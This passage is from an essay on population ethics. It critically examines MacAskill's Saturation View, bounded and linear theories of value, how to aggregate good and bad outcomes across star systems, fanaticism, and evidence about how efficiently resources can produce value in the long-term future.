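The toy version also avoids the repugnant conclusion. One experience of each outer kind, all with wellbeing 10, gives a value of about 8, but barely good experiences can never be worth more than 1 in total, because they add value only in the central cell. The mere addition paradox fails at its second step, which equalises wellbeing. If the kinds of experience stay the same, this step cannot produce a world of barely good experiences, because the outer kinds are never barely good.

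This result assumes that barely good experiences can illuminate only a limited part of the space, an assumption MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*. One of his independent reasons for it is that a creative insight or a sense of the sublime cannot be only barely good. But he also defends it by appealing to the repugnance of the repugnant conclusion. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that he calibrated the map of experiences against moral intuitions instead of basing it on independent facts. Fitting a theory to judgements about cases is normal in ethics, but it means that avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not extra evidence for this theory.

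The theory also does not avoid every version of the conclusion. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The Saturation View* describes beings whose complex and unique experiences include great joys and great agonies that almost cancel out. Each life is barely worth living, but the experiences differ so much that they hardly saturate. Forethought's draft calls these "rollercoaster lives" and accepts that enough of them could be better than any given population of excellent lives, a result MacAskill does not find repugnant.

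### Fanaticism and the reason for a ceiling

Value has an upper limit, V_max, so a sure outcome B is better than any gamble that yields nothing if it fails, provided the chance of success is below V(B)/V_max. In the toy version, where V_max is 9, a sure world worth 2 is better than any such gamble with less than a two-in-nine chance of success.

Any ceiling on value eventually gives a reason to stop accepting the devil's trades, each of which multiplies total wellbeing by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999, but MacAskill thinks that his gives a principled one. Suppose each of the nine cells starts with an intensity of 1. The first trade raises φ from 0.5 to 0.91 in every cell, which is well worth a 0.1% risk. After three trades φ is 0.999, and a fourth would add less than the risk takes away. By then, multiplying wellbeing by ten does little more than add copies of experiences that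 already exist in abundance.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why the curve should have a hard ceiling instead of being a logarithm. A logarithm at each point would also make Variety better than Homogeneity, but it would let enough copies outweigh any varied world, which would bring back fanaticism. The ceiling therefore requires the stronger judgement that some varied world is better than any number of copies of a single excellent experience. MacAskill makes this judgement, but someone could believe that variety matters and still reject it.

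### Variety that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person worse off and nobody better off, and he asks what we could say to that person. He quotes *Deep Utopia*, in which Bostrom distinguishes the question of how interesting a utopia is to look at from the question "How good is it to live in?"

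The Saturation View departs further from the Pareto principle than bounded total utilitarianism does, because it violates the principle even when every outcome is certain, while bounded total utilitarianism violates it only for gambles. MacAskill replies that the value of variety concerns the pattern of the whole world, and that anyone who values art, knowledge or nature for its own sake must also reject strict Pareto. This reply won't persuade someone who values only wellbeing.

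MacAskill's other reply compares the universe to a single life. If you choose a varied life over one moment repeated, some of your moments will be worse than the best one, but that is no reason to regret the choice. MacAskill suggests that if the boundaries between people do not matter morally, the same is true of choosing a varied universe over one life repeated. The comparison is weakest at the point Thornley challenges, because one person lives through all the parts of a varied life, but nobody lives through all the lives in a varied universe.

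Thornley's point about beneficiaries applies even when nobody loses. Suppose two strangers who will never meet each have an equally happy hour. On the Saturation View, the world is better if their hours are of different kinds, even though neither stranger could notice or benefit from the difference. A defender can answer that nobody experiences the sum of wellbeing either. But the sum changes only if there is a change in who exists or in how well off someone is, while variety can change without either.

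Some readers suspect that the intuition against repetition is really about wellbeing. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that people in Homogeneity would have no genuine relationships with anyone different from themselves, and so would be worse off than the case stipulates. A commenter under MacAskill's replies adds that repetition would seem much less bad if the repeated unit were an improved version of the whole Earth. Common-sense utopia is already rich and varied, so disliking one moment replayed for ever is weak evidence that a second utopia, around another star, is worth less than the first.

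### Trivial novelties and repeated suffering

Another newsletter reader objects that one person's first taste of a new sweet could outweigh lives of bliss for any number of people, if bliss of that kind is already common enough. In the toy version, if red experiences total four million units of wellbeing, doubling them adds about 0.000002 to the value of the world, while a single experience with a wellbeing of 0.01 in the opposite corner adds about 0.0075.

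Forethought's draft reduces the problem by using *soft saturation*, which keeps φ almost straight until intensity is high. For example, x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10) is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when halfway to its limit. Cases like the sweet would then arise only where there are extraordinarily many near-copies, though they would remain possible in principle.

The formula's implications for suffering are more troubling. If it treats good and bad alike, doubling four million units of one kind of suffering also changes the value of the world by only 0.000002, so a slight pleasure of a new kind could justify it. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He replies that any view with a lower limit on value has similar implications once it ranks gambles by expected value. Letting suffering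 add up without limit would avoid the problem but bring back fanaticism, because a tiny chance of enough suffering could then outweigh an almost certain utopia.

The symmetrical formula also implies that varied torture is worse than the same amount of uniform torture. Some readers found this implausible, and MacAskill has only a weak intuition in its favour. He suggests that a version of the view could treat all bad experiences as a single kind, so that their variety would make no difference.

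### Saturation in an infinite universe

The infinite universe that Bostrom used to argue against Unification is also a problem here. If every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, illumination is complete everywhere and nothing we do can increase it. Several readers raised this objection, and Forethought concedes in its draft that we may well live in such a world.

The theory does have advantages in infinite worlds. It gives every world a definite value, even one with infinite amounts of both happiness and suffering. It also implies that a world with infinitely many copies of one good experience improves when a few good experiences of very different kinds are added. On the ordinary total view, the sum is infinite either way. For worlds that are already saturated, MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely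 small quantities. One more good experience then adds an infinitely small amount of value, which is enough to break ties.

MacAskill's theory may not preserve the value of variety. Suppose every cell of the toy grid has the same very large background intensity B. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), each further unit of wellbeing adds about 1/B² to the value of the world, whatever kind of experience it comes from. The best policy is then to copy whichever experience yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources, which is the outcome MacAskill designed the theory to avoid. His soft-saturation function has the same effect. An exponential curve would keep variety important, because a uniform background doesn't change its shape.

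If the background is uneven, the first function favors kinds that are rare elsewhere. A kind ten times rarer counts about a hundred times as much per unit of wellbeing, so the best future for us would depend on what distant aliens experience. The draft's answer is that each experience covers only a tiny part of the space, so aliens unlike us would leave our part uncovered. The draft adds that if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, preferring to create something new would be natural. That is a fair reply about the Egyptian case, but it does not solve the problem in an infinite universe where lives like ours are also common.

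### A bounded view with a narrow target

MacAskill argues that common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best future even if value has a ceiling. If the Saturation View is even approximately right, he writes, the best futures are "a very narrow target". A future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if its diversity covered a minority of the space of possibilities. His example is a civilisation with a wide range of human and human-inspired lives but no AI, alien or other inhuman life. He mentions Katja Grace's reply to Yudkowsky that a future better than endless replay does not seem hard to specify. On the Saturation View, however, a future that merely avoided endless replay would leave most of the value unrealised.

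This is hard to see in the toy grid, because a single kind on the grid's edge can light six of the nine cells. Forethought's draft suggests that a realistic grid would need at least 10^24 cells. If one life lights about one cell, the 10^18 people of a long-lasting common-sense utopia could achieve at most a millionth of the maximum. Counting experiences instead of lives relaxes this limit, since 10^18 century-long lives contain about 3 × 10^27 seconds in total. The result then depends on how much of the space human experience can cover.

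Scale may also matter. The draft illustrates soft saturation with a case in which it could take 10^36 replicas to get halfway to the limit for one kind of life. With 10^24 kinds, it would take about 10^60 lives to get halfway to the overall ceiling. If each of the 10^22 star systems supported 10^18 people, there would be only 10^40 lives. A civilisation that varied its lives enough would therefore never come near the ceiling, and value would be almost exactly proportional to the number of star systems. Common-sense utopia would again be worth about 10^−22 of the best possible future.

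These numbers are only illustrations, and MacAskill leaves the size and cap of each region to moral judgement. Someone could get an easygoing view from the same formula by giving most of the total cap to kinds of experience that humans can have and letting each kind saturate quickly. She would then have to accept that good experiences unlike any of ours would add little value, however numerous and varied they were, which is a strange belief for someone who values variety for its own sake.

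## Adding up good and bad things separately or together

The Saturation View applies its levelling-off function to good and bad experiences separately and then subtracts the bad from the good, whereas bounded total utilitarianism subtracts first and then applies its function. The order hardly matters if a future contains almost nothing bad, but if a very large future contains even a little suffering, the order can determine whether that future is near-best or almost worthless.

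Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, both measured in star systems. One unit of good is a system as good as common-sense utopia. One unit of bad is a system whose suffering would exactly cancel one such utopia if nothing else existed. Under *separate aggregation*, the value of the future is

f(g) + f(−b).

Under *joint aggregation*, it is

f(g − b).

For positive amounts, let f be the bounded curve f(n) = 1 − 2^(−n). For negative amounts, let f be the mirror image, f(−n) = −(1 − 2^(−n)), which never falls below −1.

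Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. On this curve, the mixed future is better under joint aggregation, by 0.998 to 0.969, but worse under separate aggregation, by 0.499 to 0.969. The results differ because under joint aggregation the unit of bad cancels the tenth and least valuable unit of good, which adds only 0.001, while under separate aggregation it takes away 0.5.

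### One bad star system in 10^22

Suppose a civilisation settles all 10^22 reachable star systems, and all of them flourish except one, which is full of suffering. Under separate aggregation, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad system −0.5, so the future is worth just under 0.5 and is not mostly-great. With two bad systems it is worth 0.25, and with ten about 0.001. Under joint aggregation, a future with ten bad systems is still worth almost exactly 1.

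For comparison, the world's total wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10^22 of that is a few millionths of a cent.

A view can therefore have a low ceiling and still make mostly-great futures rare. A civilisation can easily produce enough good to come close to the ceiling, but more good from other stars then adds too little to make up for the one that went wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural procedure and conclude that bounded views of this kind are fussy. To count as mostly great, a civilisation of that size would have to be almost perfectly free of suffering. That is a lot to expect if, as *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, groups with very different values end up dividing space among themselves. One group that is cruel, careless or carrying out a threat could spoil the whole future even if it held only a tiny share of the stars.

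Separate aggregation also makes growth dangerous. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources well everywhere and the other 1% produces suffering. In the last column of the table, there is no floor, and each bad system counts as −0.5 no matter how many there are.

| Star systems settled | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
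| 7 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | just under 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | just under 1 | 0.001 | −4 |
| 10^22 | just under 1 | almost 0 | −5 × 10^19 |

Under separate aggregation with a floor, this civilisation should stop at about seven star systems, even though an eighth would be just as pleasant to live in.

In 1984, Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem, the *Absurd Conclusion*, which Beard and Kaczmarek describe in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. It concerns an enormous future population with excellent lives, except for one person in ten billion whose life is not worth living. If the value of good lives has a limit within any one period but the disvalue of bad lives has none, this future is very bad when everyone lives in the same century and very good when the same people are spread over ten billion centuries.

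Applying the limit to all of time and space at once removes the odd difference between crowding lives together and spreading them out. But Beard and Kaczmarek point out that it also leads to the absurd conclusion that life on Earth might be good despite some suffering, while life on many planets exactly like Earth would be bad. Parfit's solution was to reject the limit. On what he called the Simple View, each life worth living makes the world better, and the amount it adds does not shrink as the number of such lives grows.

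Separate aggregation also requires choosing a unit to count. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, OscarD finds separate aggregation implausible partly because the unit could be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. Suppose everyone in all 10^22 systems lives for a century and has one hour of pain, which is as bad as an ordinary hour of their lives is good. If we count whole lives, the future contains nothing bad and is worth almost 1, but if we count hours, it contains about 10^16 systems' worth of bad and is worth almost nothing. Joint aggregation gives the same answer either way, because a sum does not depend on how we group its parts.

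### Tipping the scales

Joint aggregation has a different problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale-tipping*. Suppose a universe has a million galaxies of suffering and just enough flourishing galaxies to cancel them out, making it exactly as good as extinction. If one common-sense utopia would be near-best on its own, adding it around one more star makes the entire universe near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could matter so much. On the curve used here, one extra utopia raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and four raise it to 0.94.

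The result is strange, but it does not come from joint aggregation alone. Existence independence, one of the premises behind adding up lives, already requires that if the balanced galaxies are exactly as good as nothing, then the balanced galaxies plus a utopia are exactly as good as the utopia alone. A linear view has the same implication, but it goes unnoticed because the utopia is worth only 10^−22 on that view. Scale-tipping is therefore an objection to combining existence independence with a low ceiling.

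Separate aggregation avoids scale-tipping by violating existence independence, even when no risk is involved. Suppose we can create either one good system, or three good systems and one bad one. If nothing else exists, the single good system is better, with a value of 0.5 against 0.375. If ten hellish systems already exist beyond our reach, the mixed option is better, with a total value of −0.12 against −0.50. Under joint aggregation, what exists in distant places affects which option is better only when risk is involved, so separate aggregation is worse on this point.

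A future in which 51% of the reachable systems flourish and 49% are full of suffering is more realistic than an exact balance between good and bad, and it is a harder case for joint aggregation. Under joint aggregation its value is almost exactly 1, but few people who find common-sense utopia nearly ideal would say the same of this future.

### Ever-larger hells

In most of these examples, the curve has a floor at −1. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against any floor with the example of *common-sense infernotopia*, a counterpart to common-sense utopia. In this scenario, all the solar system's resources go to sustaining a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering throughout very long lives. Suppose we are heading there and could build a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as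 bad, we should build it only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. The paper finds this at least fairly plausible, although it doesn't find a utopia ten times as large anything like ten times as good.

With a floor at −1, however, a hell of one star system is worth −0.5 and a hell of ten is worth −0.999, so it would be acceptable to risk up to a 50% chance of the larger hell to avoid the smaller one, if the alternative outcome were a painless end. If we were heading for a hell of ten systems, it would be worth risking up to a 99.9% chance of a hell of a hundred systems for the remaining chance of a painless end. Lowering the floor only makes the problem arise with larger hells, because a large enough hell comes close to any floor. Yet it always seems possible to make a hell twice as bad by making it bigger.

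Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how a floor causes problems under each procedure. Suppose the universe contains forty hellish star systems and nothing good. Under separate aggregation, turning every other reachable system into a hell would reduce the universe's value by less than 10^−12, while one happy life, counted as a hundred-billionth of a star system, would add about 7 × 10^−12. Filling the reachable universe with suffering would therefore be an improvement if it also created one happy person. Under joint aggregation, it would be worth risking a reachable universe full of suffering for a one-in-a-trillion chance of enough good to balance the original forty hells.

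Beckstead and Thomas are also especially sceptical of floors, because each extra year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. But they show that removing the floor leaves fanaticism about bad outcomes, which means that any amount of suffering for certain is better than a tiny chance of some much larger amount.

Limiting how much bad things can subtract more tightly than how much good things can add would not help separate aggregation either. Suppose good things can add at most 1 and bad things can subtract at most 0.25, and consider a mixture with a million parts of bad to one part of good. Ten systems of this mixture are worth about −0.25. Ten million systems are worth about 0.75, because they contain ten systems' worth of good. Adding more of the same mixture would therefore turn a terrible future into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views entirely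 implausible.

### When extinction looks better

If value has a low upper limit and no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a very good one. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and each hellish system is worth −0.5, and that these negative values add up without limit. The worst feasible future, in which suffering fills all 10^22 systems, is then worth −5 × 10^21. A chance of that future of about one in 10^22, roughly the chance of calling 73 coin tosses in a row correctly, would offset the value of a certain utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that, on such a view, the expected value of humanity's survival is negative unless the worst future is even less likely than that, so promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

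Much smaller hells have the same effect. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of a near-best future, worth almost 1, and a 1% chance of a future with 200 more hellish systems than good ones, worth about −100. The expected value is about 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so extinction is slightly better, even though 200 systems is a tiny fraction of 10^22.

Linear views can also give extra weight to suffering without such extreme results. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. With a weight of 10 and value linear in resources, a gamble between the best and worst feasible futures is better than extinction if the chance of the worst is below one in eleven.

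Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one way to avoid the conclusion. If humanity dies out, aliens may settle our part of the universe instead, and they might be more likely than we are to fill it with suffering. Survival would then be safer even if all that matters is avoiding hells. But this depends on facts about aliens that nobody knows. If the chance that aliens would replace us is only one in a thousand, they would have to be more than a thousand times as likely as we are to create a given hell for survival to be safer. If they would probably be kinder than us, the case for extinction is even stronger.

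Another reply is that a bad expected outcome does not make it permissible to kill everyone. MacAskill says that his series does not require consequentialism, and a moral rule against killing could forbid causing extinction. However, such a rule would not explain why we should spend money on deflecting an asteroid if the future that the asteroid would prevent has negative expected value.

A defender could also choose a floor that is low but not too low, such as −1,000,000 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. A one-in-ten-million chance of the worst future would then lower expected value by only 0.1, so survival would be worthwhile if the remaining probability were on near-best futures. But if the first few hellish systems still count about as much as before, their badness must level off after a few million systems. A floor high enough to make survival worthwhile would therefore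 make a hell that filled one large galaxy almost as bad as one that filled all 20 billion reachable galaxies.

### Average welfare and a capped population

OscarD's comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* also proposes an alternative to both procedures. His variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size, which is concave unless average welfare is below zero, when it is linear. He thinks this captures the intuition that each addition of the same good thing adds less value than the last, while each addition of the same bad thing is just as bad.

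Suppose each flourishing system has an average welfare of 1, each hellish one has an average of −1, and all have equal populations. If 1% of systems are hellish, the overall average is 0.98, so a large civilisation achieves about 98% of the maximum. It remains mostly-great until about a quarter of the systems are hellish, provided that its good lives are about as good as lives can be. The universe with 51% flourishing systems scores only 0.02, which is much more sensible than a score of almost 1. Adding one utopia to a million balanced pairs of galaxies raises the average by only about 5 × 10^−18, so it no longer makes a large difference to the score.

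MacAskill replied that this view avoids scale-tipping but still has three problems: it would have to concern the difference humanity makes, or it would be linear in practice; it violates separability; and it probably makes near-term extinction very good in expectation. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and part of why he favours totalism, but said he had mainly wanted to show that scale-tipping was avoidable.

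The proposal avoids scale-tipping only when the balance shifts towards the good. When average welfare is negative, the proposal multiplies it by population, which gives total welfare. Suppose the concave function is N/(N + 1), where N is the number of systems, so that one utopia is worth 0.5 and no future can be worth more than 1. Adding one hellish system to the balanced galaxies then lowers the value from 0 to −1, which is as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it. People who think suffering never becomes less important may accept this, but they can then no longer object that a tiny change in the balance should never matter so much.

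### How narrow the easygoing views are

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a bounded view is easygoing only if its ceiling is low, applies to the difference humanity makes, and limits the combined value of good and bad things. They call this a narrow slice of all possible views and think it has serious problems. Narrowness alone proves little, since nobody knows how to measure the space of moral views, and a very specific view could still be correct. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the views they exclude are fussy and whether the remaining ones are implausible.

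An exponential ceiling on the value of the whole universe does not become linear when the background is large, so the ceiling does not have to apply to the difference humanity makes. But this exception is hard to defend if the future might be bad. If the exponential curve continues below zero without a floor, n hellish systems are worth 1 − 2^n. Forty of them are worth about −10^12, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of them would outweigh a near-best future.

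Bad systems also reduce the value of the future less on concave views without a ceiling, which Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside, than on the bounded curve. On the logarithmic curve, under separate aggregation, one hellish system among 10^22 reduces the value of the future only from 1 to 0.986. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 10^11 hellish systems, roughly the number in one large galaxy. That is still a very demanding standard, since it amounts to about one system in a hundred billion. Under joint aggregation, a future in which 1% of systems are hellish is worth more than 0.999 on the same curve.

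The most important gap in Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument concerns ceilings of intermediate height. They consider raising the ceiling so that a small amount of suffering no longer ruins a future, but reply that the view then becomes approximately linear, and fussy for the same reasons as linear views. This is true only if the ceiling is very high. Suppose n good star systems are worth 1 − 2^(−n/H), where H is the number needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and H is 10^20, or 1% of the reachable stars. Suppose also that a civilisation settles every system but achieves only a tenth of the possible good, and that a thousandth of its resources produce suffering. Even when good and bad are added up separately, the good is worth 0.999 and the bad −0.067, so the future is near-best at 0.93. On a linear view it would be worth about 0.1.

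With this ceiling, removing the floor also has much less extreme results. If each hellish system is as bad as the first good one is good, the worst feasible future is worth about −69. A gamble between the best and worst feasible futures is then better than extinction as long as the chance of the worst is below about 1.4%, whereas without this ceiling it would have to be below one in 10^22. So the view is easygoing if surviving civilisations usually settle most of what they can reach and keep suffering rare.

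However, common-sense utopia is worth only about 7 × 10^−21 on this view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a ceiling particularly unmotivated if it conflicts with our intuitions about that utopia, and they are right that those intuitions cannot justify this one. The paradoxes of tiny probabilities could justify it, but they are equally compatible with a ceiling a million times higher, which would make value practically linear.

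Their argument is much stronger against the view that common-sense utopia is mostly-great. That view needs a ceiling on value of no more than about two such utopias, and with a ceiling that low, the problem of the floor arises whether good and bad things are added up separately or together. If the floor is similarly close to zero, vast increases in suffering hardly matter. If there is no floor, a tiny chance of a large hell makes extinction better than survival. Scale-tipping is a weaker objection, because it follows from a principle that Moorhouse and MacAskill find attractive, and averaging avoids at least half of it. Neither averaging nor a different way of combining good and bad things sets a plausible limit on how bad a future can be.

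## Estimates of how much value ordinary uses of resources would capture

On a linear view, a future can fall short of the best by leaving resources unused or by using them for things that are not especially valuable. Because the value of separate regions adds up, a future's value, as a fraction of the best feasible value, is the share of all resources it uses times their average efficiency. Efficiency is the value produced per unit of resources, as a fraction of what the best use would produce. A civilisation that used half of all resources at a hundredth of the best efficiency would achieve 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5% of the best feasible value. One that used 70% of them would need an average efficiency above 0.71 to reach a mostly-great future.

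### How much a civilisation could reach

If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, as Ord estimates, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. But only something travelling at the speed of light could reach them all. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies slower ships could reach. They counted only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's for the same volume.

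| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Share of the number reachable at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2.8% |
| 80% | 762 million | 18% |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 100% |

If the best feasible future involves launches at 99% of light speed, a civilisation that launches at 80% can achieve at most 18% of the best value, however well it uses what it reaches. This assumes that the ships coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ships that stop along the way and accelerate again can reach more, because the distance they can cover is proportional to their speed. At 80% of light speed, they would reach about half the volume that light can reach.

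A lack of energy is unlikely to prevent expansion to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors around the sun, then using their power to launch self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. If each probe carries a 30-gram copying machine, their most energy-intensive scheme takes six hours of the collectors' output. With a 500-ton machine, it takes about 11,400 years of output, which is still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

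Delay loses little of the reachable volume at first. Ord estimates that waiting 100 million years loses about 2% of it, and waiting a billion years about 20%. On a linear view, even the billion-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised efficiency by more than a quarter.

A civilisation that reaches a star might also use only a small fraction of the energy available from it. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into black holes can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If value is proportional to the energy used, a civilisation that lived on starlight in every galaxy might achieve less than 2% of the value the same stars could support.

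### Value per unit of resources

Efficiency could vary far more than the share of resources used. Common-sense utopia supports a hundred billion people around one star. By Bostrom's figures for computing power, the same star could run about 10^25 simulated human minds. If those minds are conscious and just as happy, the utopia uses its star system at only 10^−14 of the maximum efficiency, and its linear value falls from 10^−22 to 10^−36. If only biological people count, the utopia already supports more than the ten billion people per star that Bostrom assumed.

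When energy is used might matter almost as much, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that saved its energy for about 500 billion years could perform up to a trillion times as much computation with it. He treats this as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures, and he notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting is useful.

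These comparisons show what is possible, but how much value an ordinary future would capture depends on the efficiency of the uses people are likely to choose. If these efficiencies follow a narrow bell curve, most uses are close to the best. The best uses can be many times better than a typical one if the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve.

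The lognormal distribution, a standard example, is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. In the table, the best use is at the 99.99th percentile, about 3.7 standard deviations above the median on that scale, and the civilisation uses every reachable star.

| Each standard deviation multiplies efficiency by | Best use compared with the median | Value if all resources go to the median use | Value if uses vary across the distribution |
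|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 times | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 13 times | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5,200 times | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

All three distributions are lognormal, but an ordinary future is mostly-great on the first and nearly worthless on the third. How much value it captures therefore depends on how wide the spread of efficiency is, as well as on whether the tail is heavy.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the distribution of efficiency is likely to have a heavy tail, as do the distributions of wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. This may be because efficiency is the product of many factors, in which case one low factor is enough to make the total low. For example, if a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02.

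This argument depends on how closely the factors are related. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that their product exceeds 0.5 is less than 0.1% if they are independent, and 13% if they always have the same value. A civilisation wise enough to get four of them right is probably more likely than average to get the fifth right, so the true chance may be somewhere in between.

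Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that uncertainty about the tail is enough, because averaging a light-tailed distribution with a heavy-tailed one produces a heavy tail. But someone who gives 90% credence to the first row of the table and 10% to the third should be 90% confident that ordinary uses capture about half of the best value, which the averaged distribution does not show.

### Evidence from peak experiences

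If happiness is what matters, the range of human experience provides some evidence about how much better the best uses of resources could be than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If the bliss lasted five seconds, his claim, taken literally, implies that it was about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that he was exaggerating.

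Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) looked for better evidence in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people have such experiences often enough for them to matter. In a 2019 pilot survey on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, they asked people to recall their most intense pleasures and pains, describe the strongest, and rate each from 0 to 10. Respondents then compared the strongest with the second strongest, saying how many times as intense it was. Of 110 responses, the researchers removed 13 as likely bots or careless answers, leaving 97 adults aged 21 to 64.

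| Strongest compared with second strongest | Median | Middle half of answers | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (77 clear answers) | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.5 | 6.0 | 99 |
| Pain (77 clear answers) | 2 times | 1.5 to 5 | 5.6 | 50 |

The researchers had already excluded answers of 100 or more. They reason that if the top two experiences typically differ by a factor of two, only a few more steps of that size would produce a hundredfold range. But the ratings from 0 to 10 implied much smaller differences. The stated ratio was larger than the ratio between the two ratings for 88% of respondents on pleasure and 86% on pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room at the top of the scale, but people may also exaggerate when asked "how many times".

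The researchers also simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. A lognormal distribution of intensities matched the pattern of answers better than a normal one, but they rescaled the real and simulated ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so this tests the pattern of the differences rather than their size. With the spread they used, someone who remembered 1,000 experiences would typically find the strongest only about 1.2 times as intense as the next, well below the reported factor of two. A wider spread would fit the size better, but a few respondents who use large numbers loosely could produce a similar pattern.

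Research on perception gives some evidence the other way. According to the *Weber–Fechner law*, which holds roughly for light, sound and weight, felt intensity grows with the logarithm of physical intensity. Raising a stimulus from a thousand to a million times the faintest perceptible level only doubles the sensation. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some evidence that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. If so, stronger stimuli would do little to produce extreme pleasure.

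The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the logarithm applies within each type of experience and the differences between types are large. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be vastly better than eating ice cream. Some pain scales assume enormous differences. On one used for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as bad as a 5, and the entomologist Justin Schmidt suggested that each point on his index of insect stings means ten times as much pain as the point below it.

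Even if some experiences were a hundred times as intense as others, that would not show that they produce a hundred times as much value per unit of energy, because nobody knows whether more intense experiences need more energy. If ecstasy is a hundred times as good as mild contentment but takes a hundred times as much energy, the two are equally efficient.

### Gambles people refuse

*Beyond Existential Risk* also reports straw polls on how much people would give up for better experiences than any they have had. Most people refused a gamble with equal chances of death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This is weak evidence about how good those experiences could be. Taken at face value, the refusals imply that such a life is less than twice as good as an ordinary one, which would mean that its enormous length counts for little too. They probably reflect a fear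 of death or a view about long lives instead.

Two other choices involve no risk of death. In each, one option is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. The paper finds the guaranteed ten years better, or at least not clearly worse, in both cases. The three-day option involves no gamble, so risk aversion cannot explain both answers.

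If value adds up over time, preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,000 times as good as the best human moments. These judgements rule out only the most extreme differences. The best possible experience could still be 900 times as good, and if both kinds of experience took the same resources, a universe full of people at their happiest would then be worth about 0.001 on a linear view.

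Human experience may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel, because we did not evolve to be happy. It is much easier to cause terrible pain than rapturous joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains this by the fact that an animal can die in a minute and lose all its future offspring, but can gain nothing comparable so quickly. Minds without this history might have joys as intense as our worst agonies. People also struggle to imagine experiences that no human brain can have, so their refusal to gamble on such experiences may show only a lack of imagination.

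These estimates assume that value consists of pleasant experience. If it consists of satisfied preferences, we would need to know whether a being that wants its life a thousand times as strongly as we want ours gains a thousand times as much from it. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is hard to see what evidence could show how much better the deepest possible appreciation is than enjoying a sunset.

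### How extreme the best uses need to be

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on what it calls *extremity of the best*, roughly the claim that the most efficient uses of resources yield more than a thousand times as much value as the average of the other likely uses that have positive value. The paper warns against inferring this from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors reliably makes working cars, even though almost all possible arrangements of matter are not working cars.

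The same warning applies where *No Easy Eutopia* appeals to the astronomical number of things future beings could do with resources. Some people will deliberately try to make whatever is best, which adds some probability at the top of the distribution. Physics also limits how much computation, and perhaps how much value, a given amount of matter can support, so the tail must have an end.

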